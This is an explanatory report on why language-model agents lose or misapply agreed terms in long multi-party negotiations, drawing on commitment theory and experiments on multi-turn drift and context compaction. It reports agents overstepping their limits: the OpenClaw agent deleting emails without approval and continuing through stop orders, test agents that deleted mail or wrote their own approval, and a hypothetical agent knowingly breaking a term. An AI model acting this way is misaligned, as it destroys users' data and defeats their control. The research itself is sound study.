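# Keeping AI agents faithful to commitments across long multi-party exchanges

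## What is a commitment, and what does it take to keep one among many parties?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task over many steps. It reads messages, decides what to do next, uses tools such as a calendar or a payment service, and writes to people and other agents. Companies, laboratories and individuals increasingly let such agents negotiate for them. An agreement is of little use unless the agents that made it still have its terms weeks later and act on them.

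Even keeping the terms of a commitment available is difficult, because a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, a limit called its context window. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the window as an agent's short-term memory and lists the outside stores that developers add to get past it. Agents need these stores because telling a model a new fact doesn't permanently change the model, which can use the fact only while it remains in the window. Messages share the window with attached documents, tool output and the agent's own working notes, and when it is full, something has to be removed. Often the agent's software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction.

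The problem grows with several parties because each agent has its own context window and its own summary. People who pass messages between agents also lose information. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) describes two engineers who each work with an AI assistant and paste the assistants' output to each other through a chat application. One forwards an installation guide that lacks the local configuration and exact software versions, and it takes three round trips for anyone to identify the missing constraint.

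An invented case makes the matter concrete. Four research groups, North, South, East and West, want to buy and share a microscope. Each sends an agent to negotiate, and the four agents exchange 400 messages. Somewhere among the price quotes, the calendar queries and the abandoned proposals, they agree on four terms:

- T1: the groups split the costs 40/30/20/10, in the order North, South, East, West.
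- T2: South has the microscope on Tuesdays.
- T3: West pays only if the microscope is delivered by 1 March.
- T4: nobody lends the microscope to outsiders unless East consents.

### Who owes what to whom

Computer scientists defined the parts of an agreement between agents well before language models existed. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation with four places, written C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p, and G is the group within which the two deal with each other and which settles their disputes. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, leave out the group for simplicity and add a separate place for the "if": C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). Here the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the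 consequent if the antecedent comes true.

Both definitions concern results rather than particular actions. It doesn't matter for T3 whether the manufacturer, a courier or North's own van brings the microscope, as long as it arrives in time.

The four terms look simple until one fills in the places.

| Term | Who owes | To whom | What | Under what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Each group | The other three | Its share of the costs | None, except for West |
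| T2 | North, East, West | South | Leaving the microscope free on Tuesdays | None |
| T3 | West | The other three | Its 10 per cent | Delivery by 1 March |
| T4 | North, South, West | East | Not lending to outsiders | East has not consented |

T3 is a condition on West's part of T1, not a separate debt, so a record that contains only T1 misstates West's position even though every figure in it is right. The table also shows that the terms do not settle who covers the missing tenth if delivery comes late and West pays nothing, so an agent that "remembers" an answer has made it up.

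T4 also differs from the others in when it must be true. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, separate content that must become true at some moment within a period from content that must stay true throughout it. West's payment is the first kind, so the agents can mark it as done once West has paid. T4 is the second kind, so they can't mark it as done while the groups own the microscope, and a single loan breaks it. Nobody has much reason to mention T4 as long as everyone complies.

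### From proposal to fulfilment or breach

Suppose West's agent writes, in message 60, that West will pay its share if the microscope arrives by 1 March. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether such a message commits West by itself or only after a reply. Cristiano Castelfranchi holds that a commitment exists only once the creditor accepts it. Singh argues in a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, that the debtor's word is enough. A customer who receives a merchant's offer may say nothing for a week and then buy. If the offer did not exist until the customer acknowledged it, there would be no good account of where the two parties stood during that week.

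Singh's position is persuasive for promises about one's own conduct, but it does not extend to promises about someone else's. When North's agent proposes the 40/30/20/10 split, it can bind North to 40 per cent, but it can only ask South for 30. Fornara and Colombetti call this second case a "precommitment": a request creates it, the party that would owe accepts or rejects it, and it lapses after a set time if no answer comes. Singh reaches a similar result by nesting one commitment inside another. In T1, North would commit to pay 40 per cent if the others commit to pay their shares. Either way, T1 needs all four parties to agree, so an agent that records a deal after three agreements and one silence has made an error.

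In the scheme of Telang and colleagues, T3 is at first conditional, so West has bound itself but does not yet have to pay. If the microscope arrives on 20 February, the commitment becomes "detached", meaning that the condition has been met and West owes the money. If 1 March passes without a delivery, the commitment expires without a violation and West owes nothing. A detached commitment is fulfilled if West pays and violated if payment becomes impossible or West calls it off. West could therefore terminate its commitment by withdrawing in January, but withdrawing on 21 February, after the delivery, would be a breach.

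Parties can also transfer a commitment or end it without fulfilling it. The six operations in Singh's 1999 list are create, discharge (fulfil), cancel, release, delegate and assign. Delegation replaces the debtor, as when East takes over West's tenth. Assignment replaces the creditor, as when South passes its Tuesdays to North. The debtor can cancel a commitment, subject to the group's rules. Only the creditor or the group as a whole can release the debtor, so North cannot release South from T4, however senior North's director is. The authority to release a particular commitment is called standing. Fornara and Colombetti instead let only the creditor cancel a commitment once it exists.

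The list does not include amendment, which takes two steps. For South to move from Tuesdays to Wednesdays, it has to release the others from the old term, and they have to take on a new one. An agent that records only one of these steps leaves South with either two days a week or none.

### Offers, predictions, intentions and instructions

Earlier software agents exchanged messages in formal languages that defined the effect of each type of message. Language-model agents write ordinary prose, which Bădică and colleagues consider more flexible but also more ambiguous. Much of what the four agents write in 400 messages sounds like a commitment but isn't one.

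On Singh's account, an offer already binds the party that makes it, but only if the other side accepts it and only for as long as custom allows. In his example of price quotes, a business supplier's quote may hold for 30 days and an airline's for a minute, while a broker who quotes a share price to a trader is usually just reporting the last sale. The words may be identical each time. Likewise, "South at 30 per cent" can be an opening bid in message 40 and a settled term in message 210, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding messages.

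A prediction does not oblige anyone to make it come true. If North's agent writes that the microscope should arrive in February and it arrives in April, North was wrong but has not broken a promise. North has still committed itself in a weaker sense. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) distinguishes practical commitments, which are about what someone will do, from dialectical commitments, which are about what someone claims is true. North's forecast is a dialectical commitment, so another party can fairly ask North to defend or withdraw it.

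A commitment is owed to another party, unlike an intention, which is private. Singh points out that an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats owes a seat to every ticket holder, though it plainly doesn't intend to seat them all. Conversely, South's agent may fully intend to clean the microscope every Friday, and may have written this in its working notes, without owing it to anyone.

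Instructions are the easiest to confuse with commitments, because an agent receives both as text in the same context window. South's director may tell South's agent never to go above 30 per cent. This instruction binds the agent to its own director, and the other three groups do not see it and have no claim under it. The director can withdraw it at will, but cannot do the same with T4, because South owes T4 to East.

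### A public list of what each speaker has accepted

If commitments are public, someone can keep a list of them. The idea goes back to *Fallacies*, a 1970 book by the philosopher and early computer scientist Charles Hamblin. Hamblin thought that many errors of reasoning could be understood only as illegitimate moves in a conversation, and he designed simple dialogue games to show this. According to teaching notes on the book from McMaster University, the games have rules for what a speaker may say at a given point and rules for "commitment-stores", which track what each speaker is committed to at each turn.

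A store records what a speaker has accepted, not what the speaker believes. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, drawing on memories of Hamblin's seminar, reports that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed" and that inner states played no part in the rules. The games could therefore be used between people and computers, or between computers alone. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, reports that Hamblin described the contents of a store as a kind of persona, which others reconstruct from what a speaker has said and done. A speaker adds a statement to the store by asserting it or by answering a question that takes it for granted. Suppose South's agent asks, "Will West's 10 per cent go to North's account?", and West's agent replies "Yes". By the rules, West has now accepted that it will pay 10 per cent. Two honest record-keepers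 could still disagree about whether West has also given up the condition in T3.

A commitment recorded as a public entry doesn't depend on what the parties believe, which is also a practical advantage. Mutual belief in an agreement requires each party to believe in it, believe that the others do, believe that the others believe that it does, and so on. Singh objects that such belief is fragile, since a doubt at any level dissolves it, and that parties who send messages with unpredictable delays cannot in general create it at all. If agreement required mutual belief, four agents writing to each other at odd hours could never agree on anything.

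Hamblin's stores left two questions open. One is how to handle commitments that nobody has stated. Walton, who developed the idea further with the logician Erik Krabbe, divides the store into a light side of explicit commitments and a dark side of those that others can only infer. The test for a dark-side commitment is to ask the player whether they are committed to it. In some of Walton's games, if a player wrongly denies such a commitment, it moves to the light side.

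The other matter is withdrawal. In Hamblin's basic game, as Walton notes, a participant could answer "no commitment" to every question and never become committed to anything. Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) examines when a speaker must keep a commitment and when the speaker may retract it, which depends on the kind of conversation. An inquiry in which each step builds on the last can permit few retractions. In a negotiation, Walton writes, a commitment is a concession made to gain one from the other side, rather than a claim that something is true. Retracting it therefore undermines what the other side gave in return.

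A Hamblin store, which lists what each speaker has accepted, is a good start for the microscope but not quite enough. It doesn't record the creditor, so nobody can tell from it that East, and not South, can waive T4. Liu proposes that each person's agents work from a lasting ledger, and raises the question, unanswered in the older research, of whose store it is. If each of the four groups keeps its own ledger, any of them could record T3 incorrectly.

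### Lost, misrecorded or broken

In May the microscope is in an outside company's laboratory. North's agent lent it out without East's consent. Here are three histories that end this way.

In one case, the agents settled T4, the term on lending, in message 112. North's agent later replaced its early messages with a summary that left the term out. When the company asked, the agent saw that the calendar was free and said yes.

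In another case, North's agent has a note saying that it needs South's consent for lending. The agent carefully follows the note and asks South, which agrees, but nobody has ever made that term.

In the last case, the agent had T4 word for word. The company offered a good fee, East was slow to reply, and the agent went ahead.

East has the same complaint in all three cases, and the theory of commitments supports it each time. Singh gives the example of a trustworthy friend who promises a lift to the airport and forgets. Singh counts this as a violation, even if nobody would call it deceit, because outsiders can observe whether the friend gave the lift but not what the friend was thinking. That is the right rule for deciding whether East has been wronged. It doesn't help anyone prevent another violation, and for that purpose the three histories have little in common.

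The remedy for a lost term is to store it outside the conversation. If the four groups do this with T4, and North's agent has to read it before answering any loan request, leaving T4 out of the summary does no harm.

The same storage does not help an agent whose note contains the wrong name. It may make matters worse, because the agent rereads the error in an official-looking source each time it has to decide. To correct the error, the agent needs to compare its note with the original messages or the other parties' copies. An experiment by Liu suggests how much checking can matter. In 1,908 trials, a leading language model answered questions after receiving an incorrect claim from another source. The model adopted the claim in 4.2 per cent of cases when it had full means of checking, and in 54.2 per cent when Liu removed those means and the claim arrived first. Liu treats the results as exploratory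 because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. The experiment also used factual questions rather than agreements. But the gap is large, and an agent that inherits a colleague's summary is in much the same position as a model that cannot check.

Neither storage nor comparison helps with the agent that knew the term and lent the microscope anyway, because its record was already correct. Its conduct has to change, and Singh describes two broad ways to do that. Regulation leaves the agent free to break the term but attaches consequences, as when an online marketplace closes the account of a buyer who will not pay. Regimentation makes the forbidden act impossible. For example, the groups could fit the microscope's booking system with a lock that blocks outside loans until East confirms. Singh is wary of regimentation among independent parties because it takes away the autonomy that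 made them separate parties to begin with. For T4, the loss of autonomy seems small. The lock would also have stopped the forgetful agent, provided that whoever set it up had the right term and entered East's name, not South's.

Some failures don't show up as a breach. Suppose the agents lose T3, the microscope arrives in April, and West's agent pays its 10 per cent on request. Nobody has broken a promise and nobody complains, but the words that protected West were lost, so it has paid money it did not owe.

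To tell the cases apart, one can ask North's agent, just before it acts, what the groups agreed about lending. An agent that has lost T4 will have nothing to report, one with a faulty note will name South, and one that is about to break the term knowingly may well state it correctly. But the question can also draw the agent's attention to a term in its context window that it would otherwise have overlooked, so a correct answer does not prove that the agent would have considered the term without being asked.

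## How do language models lose track of terms still present in the conversation?

Suppose nobody has summarised the microscope negotiation, and all 400 messages still fit in the context window of North's agent. The agent can read message 112, in which the groups settled T4, the term on lending, but it may still answer the outside company as if that message did not exist. Since 2025, several experiments have found that language models do much worse when information is spread over several messages than when it all comes in one. Performance drops even in conversations far too short to fill the context window.

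### One task, told in pieces

For the best-known experiment, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took about 600 tasks from existing tests and split each task's instruction, normally given all at once, into pieces. In one task, a school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long Jay needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions the opponent, the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

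A second language model plays the user. It has all the pieces of the instruction and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever fits the exchange and rewording it lightly. The researchers do not warn the model under test that more is coming. The tested model can ask a question, discuss the problem or answer, and software scores each complete answer. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, and the model receives the score of its best answer. It therefore gets several attempts in conversation but only one when it receives the whole instruction at once, which should make the conversation easier.

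All 15 models did worse when a task was spread over several messages, on all six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, arithmetic, captioning tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues report an overall fall of 25 points, from 90 per cent to 65. That can't be an average over all six tasks, because captions and summaries earn low marks even in a single message, and the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averages only 78 across the six. The models lost an average of 39 per cent of their score when each was compared with itself on each task, which is a firmer figure.

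To check whether splitting and rewording the instructions had damaged them, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in one message. The models kept 95 per cent of their original performance. The pieces therefore contained nearly everything the models needed, and most of the loss came from spreading them over a conversation.

Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times, which let them distinguish a loss of aptitude from a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. A model that averages 60 per cent may solve six tasks out of ten every time and lack the ability to solve the other four. Or it may be able to solve nine of them but succeed only about two times in three.

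The models' aptitude fell by 16 per cent, but their unreliability rose by 112 per cent. A model's good and bad runs on the same task differed by about 50 points. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, still showed a gap of around 30 points when the randomness in their word choice was set to its lowest level. This unreliability is worse than a lack of skill for anyone who sends an agent to negotiate, because the agent may handle the terms perfectly in a rehearsal and get them wrong the next day.

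### Newer models

The effect has shrunk slightly in newer models. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The biggest gains were in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent replication from September, tested five models on 627 split instructions and scored only the final answer. It included GPT-4o, which allows comparison with the results of Laban and colleagues. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points compared with whole instructions, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7, and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. Two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3.2 and the small Qwen3-14B, lost 21.1 and 22.4. Grok scored highest on whole instructions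 but lost more than Luna, so skill at the task does not guarantee that a model will perform steadily across a conversation.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result than the first two teams found. GPT-5.2's score fell from over 90 per cent to 48.5 per cent, a larger drop than the older GPT-4o-mini suffered in the same test. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference between the studies. Liu and colleagues left out captions and summaries, and summaries suffered least in the replication by Li and colleagues. The remaining tasks included database queries and software commands, on which models lose most. Software commands are especially relevant here because they are close to what an agent does when it acts on an agreement, such as making a booking or a payment.

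### Early guesses

One explanation for why a model does worse with the same information is that it answers too soon, fills the gaps with assumptions and never corrects them. Laban and colleagues looked at programming and arithmetic, the two tasks in which the timing of the first answer varied enough to compare. Models averaged 30.9 in conversations where they made their first full attempt in the opening fifth, and 64.4 where they waited until the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as the conversation went on. Even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer than correct programs written from a whole instruction, possibly because the models built on their old drafts instead of starting again.

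These are correlations, and the conversations with early answers may have differed in other ways. To test the effect directly, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score across 2,973 conversations rose by only 2.7 points, which suggests that stale guesses were not the whole problem.

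The average effect was small because large gains on some tasks offset large losses on others. Scores rose by 22.3 points on software commands but fell by 13.3 points on programming, presumably because the deleted replies contained useful work. Among tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, the deletion turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Replacing a reply usually made no difference. On average, it helped in 31.5 per cent of cases and hurt in 10.8 per cent. Rerunning a conversation can also change its outcome, so the team compared edited with unedited reruns on one model, Qwen3-14B. The edited reruns still did 8.5 points better. Early guesses are therefore a cause of failure, but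 an agent cannot protect itself by discarding everything it has written.

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait for all the details before answering. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have if the same details had arrived in one message. On arithmetic, this recovered between 75 and 100 per cent of the performance lost in conversation. Each model was its own teacher for the final answers, so it must already have had the ability to produce them.

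### Position and length

A model may also use some parts of its context window less than others. In Laban and colleagues' summarising task, the user supplied new documents with each message and the model had to cite the ones it used. By the eighth message, 20 per cent of the citations went to documents from the latest message and only 8 per cent to those from each of the second and third. The models underused the early middle of the conversation, which is roughly where message 112 of 400 falls.

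Position doesn't explain everything, however. When Li and colleagues replaced single replies, the benefit had almost no correlation with the reply's distance from the end of the conversation (−0.005), so a model's old mistake can do as much harm as a recent one.

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested the effect of length by giving 18 models deliberately simple tasks with varying amounts of surrounding text. Performance fell unevenly as the text grew. They also added distractors, which are statements that resemble the right answer but are wrong. According to The Decoder, one distractor noticeably lowered success, and four lowered it further. Anthropic's Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's GPT models tended to give plausible but wrong answers.

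Negotiations produce distractors naturally, because every abandoned proposal is one. If the four agents discussed 25 per cent for South, then 35, and finally settled on 30, the conversation contains two wrong answers to the question of what South owes, both worded much like the correct one.

Yet length cannot explain the losses in Laban's experiment. Laban and colleagues (2026) note in the conference version of their paper that most of the conversations had fewer than 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The losses also appeared when an instruction was split across only two messages. In a 400-message negotiation, length would add to whatever problems already occur in short exchanges.

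### Imitation of its own replies

In an ordinary conversation, much of the text a model reads is its own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied how errors and habits spread from one reply to the next. Using 150 real conversations between people and a chatbot, they had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies. Another model, acting as judge, flagged 104 of these replies (14.3 per cent) for carrying over errors or habits from earlier ones.

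The most frequent kind was a model that continued on its earlier course even though the user had just given a new instruction. In a related example, a user asked for a program that groups data using UMAP, then later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched methods but kept a setting meant for UMAP, which introduced a bug. An agent could easily make the same mistake with an amended agreement, adopting the new term but leaving part of the old one in place.

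Huang and colleagues then tested whether the content of the earlier replies caused the problem, or only their length. They replaced the replies with unrelated text of equal length (encyclopedia passages or random code) and had GPT-5.2 write the flagged replies again. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. In one of the new replies, the model apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", as though it had written the filler.

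The score of 96 out of 96 somewhat overstates the support for the explanation. The team reran only replies that had already gone wrong, and some of those would have come out right on any second attempt. A model also can't repeat an error that somebody has removed. But Li and colleagues, using a different method, also found that the content of a model's earlier replies affected its scores, while their length hardly mattered. On 264 conversations, replacing each earlier reply with a short "Acknowledged" improved scores by 6.9 points, and repeating that word to the length of the original reply improved them by 6.8.

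### Misreading instead of forgetting

Liu and colleagues dispute that models lose track at all. They argue that the model has the facts but misreads what the user wants done with them. For example, it may treat a fragmentary follow-up as approval of its last guess when the user meant it as a correction.

The paper's best evidence that forgetting is not the main problem is a comparison of remedies on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 53.6 per cent in conversation. Adding a memory system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them when needed raised the score only to 56.5 per cent. Having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request raised it to 73.9 per cent. The memory system should have helped far more if the model were mainly forgetting.

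That is a good argument against forgetting as the explanation. Liu and colleagues also claim that better training alone can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model could recover. This doesn't fit their test, in which the user eventually supplies every piece, and the small models that Chen and colleagues trained closed most of the gap on arithmetic. Both teams can still be right that the facts were available and that the models failed to put them together. In the microscope example, an agent may quote T1 and T3 correctly when asked about each and still send West a bill in April after a late delivery, because it never combined them.

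### Does drift level off, and do reminders reverse it?

When Laban and colleagues split instructions across several messages, models became less reliable, and most of the damage came early. They cut each of 31 complex instructions into one to eight pieces, so that the number of messages changed but the task didn't. With GPT-4o, the spread between good and bad runs rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 32 points to 65 by the third message, then stayed between 53 and 59. This is mildly encouraging, because an agent would be useless long before message 400 if every further message did as much harm as the second. But the test stopped at eight messages, and the spread was already very large.

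Research on longer runs usually concerns goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the objective its operator set. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) supplied test software that other researchers have since reused. One successor, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's simulation of managing a vending machine over more than 20 million tokens, in which even capable models can fail catastrophically. A run that long exceeds the context windows of 2025 models, so the agent may have failed because it no longer had the relevant text. Goal drift also concerns an operator's instruction rather than a commitment like T4.

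Reminders help, but they don't fully restore the performance a model loses when it receives a task in pieces over a conversation. Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder on four of their tasks. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces with every new message. In the other, a final message at the end of the conversation told the model that its answers had been wrong and listed all the pieces again.

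| How the model received the pieces | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One per message, no reminder | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| All earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| All pieces repeated once, at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces in a single message, no conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

In the last two rows, the model had just received a complete list, but in one case the list followed a failed conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in that case. A reminder therefore works better in a fresh context than at the end of an old one. Laban and colleagues likewise advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything so far, then take the result to a new conversation. Telling the models in advance that details would arrive over several messages helped much less, improving scores by about 1 per cent.

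In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to maintain a short running memory instead of working from a growing transcript. It outperformed models trained on full transcripts, even when it was tested with the full transcript. The training used only arithmetic problems split into pieces, but the benefit carried over to harder mathematics and to questions about long documents.

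In all these reminders, the simulated user repeats the pieces from a master copy that contains no mistakes, but negotiators have no such copy. If North's agent works from its own list, and the list names South instead of East, every reminder repeats the error. An agent that writes its own running memory runs the same risk, and it may also leave terms out when it condenses the conversation.

### Terms that are allowed to change

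The experiments on split instructions use tasks whose requirements don't change. Laban and colleagues required that all pieces after the first mean the same in any order, so no piece can cancel an earlier one. In a negotiation, the order often determines which terms apply, and an agent that gives South's opening bid the same weight as its settled share has misunderstood the deal.

The simulated user is also a single person who wants the task done and, as Liu and colleagues complain, does not correct the model's wrong assumptions. In a negotiation, the other parties would object to some mistakes. West's agent will protest if North's agent forgets the condition that protects West, but it has less reason to point out a mistake in West's favour. Errors may therefore last longest when they benefit the party best placed to notice them. None of the experiments on split instructions tested this,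 or whether a model can keep track of which of several parties accepted a term.

Agents probably lose track of some terms sooner than others. Laban and colleagues also tested translation, giving the model two German sentences with each message, and found no loss, since a model can translate each sentence without rethinking the others. T2, South's Tuesdays, is like one of those sentences. T1 and T3 are more like the snowball problem, where the last detail changes the whole answer. An agent would probably stay right about Tuesdays for longer than about West's bill.

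The study of real chatbot conversations applies least well here. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4 per cent of users' messages needed no earlier context, and that models often did as well with only the latest exchange as with the whole history. The latest exchange is often enough when someone asks a chatbot loosely related questions. But T4 was last mentioned in message 112, so an agent that sees only the latest exchange won't see it and will lend out the microscope.

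Most importantly, a negotiated term can change without any agent having drifted. Suppose the groups validly move South from Tuesdays to Wednesdays in message 250. An agent that still reserves Tuesdays for South after that is wrong, even though it has retained the original term. If message 250 didn't exist, an agent that reserved Wednesdays would have drifted. A reviewer therefore has to look for the message that changed the term and check whether its sender had the authority to change it, because comparing an agent's current terms with the original ones can't distinguish these cases.

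Much of what researchers call getting lost is a failure to update. The model keeps its first guess after the user has supplied the missing detail, or continues with its old plan after the user has changed the instruction. Making agents adhere more strongly to earlier text would protect T4 but worsen these failures. MultiChallenge, a test of conversational ability from Scale AI, therefore scores retention and updating separately. *MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta and Siegel, lists both "instruction retention" and "reliable version editing" among the test's categories.

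A test for negotiating agents could use pairs of long conversations that differ in one message. In one version, South validly exchanges its Tuesdays for Wednesdays. In the other, South's agent only remarks that Wednesdays might have been nicer. An agent would pass only if it changed the calendar in the first case and left it alone in the second. The split-instruction experiments do not include such a pair. Laban suspects, but has not shown, that users who change their minds would cause larger losses than the ones his team measured.

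## Which terms disappear when a conversation is summarised?

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI personal assistant, to look through her email and say what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This time the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without asking, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

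Yue's explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, was that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary had lost the instruction. If so, the weeks of successful trials could not have revealed this problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. In the screenshots that Willison describes, the agent also kept running commands through three orders to stop, sent within three minutes, which the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain.

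Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's question restated the rule, so the agent could have given this answer even if nothing of the original instruction remained in its context window. The reply therefore doesn't show that the agent knowingly broke the rule.

### How compaction works

An agent's software counts the tokens in a conversation and summarises it when the count reaches a set fraction of the context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the size of the context window and α is the fraction, which the developer chooses. Most agent software sets α at 0.90 to 0.95, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

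Once the history reaches the threshold, the software sends it to a language model, often the one doing the task, and requests a summary. The wording of the request varies. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the state of the work and the next steps. OpenClaw uses a prompt called Pi, a form with fixed headings. One heading is for constraints and preferences, so OpenClaw's summariser had a place for instructions like Yue's.

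The summary then replaces the history. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average, to between half a page and a page and a half. Some systems also keep the last few messages word for word. The older messages may still be stored on disk, but they are no longer part of the model's input.

When the context window fills again, the software has the model summarise its previous summary together with the newer messages. A term that one summary leaves out can't get into the next unless somebody restates it or the agent finds it elsewhere.

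Summaries grow much less than the text they summarise. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) increased the input 48-fold, from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, but the average summary only tripled, from 981 tokens to 3,015. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one made little difference. The researchers suspect that models have learned a typical summary length from their training data.

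Which terms disappear also depends partly on chance. When Cim and colleagues had models summarise the same history ten times with the same prompt, the summaries differed in length and content, and they tended to differ more when the history was longer. So if North's agent compacted the 400 messages about the microscope twice, T4 might be in one summary and missing from the other.

### The inbox, repeated a hundred times

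Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent had a mailbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron, and tools for listing, reading, deleting and sending emails. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The software did not block deletions. Reading the mailbox took more than 100,000 tokens, at which point the software compacted the conversation with the Pi prompt. The user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not approve anything.

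The team made 20 such runs up to the compaction, then continued each one five times with a different phrase each time, giving 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

The instruction was still in the summary in 25 sessions. Five sessions share each summary, so these come from only 5 of the 20 summaries, and the percentages are rough. Even so, the agent broke the instruction much more often when the summary lacked it, deleting emails in 28 of those 75 sessions, compared with 2 of the 25 in which it was present. In the other 47 sessions without the instruction, the agent happened to delete nothing, so the user would have had no sign that the instruction was missing.

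When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same reply, and it eventually deleted eight emails. Better summaries would not have prevented these deletions, because the agent already had the instruction in its context.

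### What helps an instruction survive

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, which are lasting instructions on how a task may be done, such as "use metric, not imperial" or a ban on opening files in a confidential folder. They inserted each constraint into 150 long histories: 50 of ordinary chat, 50 of work with tools and 50 of online research. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still included the constraint. Retention is the share of constraints still included. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed with it on all of them.

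Mean retention was 17 per cent, but it varied widely between methods. The mean matches the plain average of 24 combinations of method and material, including two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five messages, the other deletes words it rates as unimportant, and both lost almost every constraint. Without them, the average is 23 per cent. The summarisers with public weights average 9 per cent, and GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, averages 50 per cent.

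| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better than the other models, even though the histories it summarised were more than twice as long, at 220,000 tokens. With the Pi prompt, it kept nearly everything in research sessions and almost nothing in chat. The team had made each chat history by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. A negotiation about one microscope is more coherent, so the chat figures are probably too pessimistic for it.

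Most summarisers kept later constraints better than earlier ones. When gpt-oss-120b used the Pi prompt on tool-use histories, it kept 36 per cent of constraints from the first user message, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Halving the histories' length raised retention by 23 points for the earliest constraints and by 1 point for the latest, which fits that explanation. Retention reached about 90 per cent in tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens.

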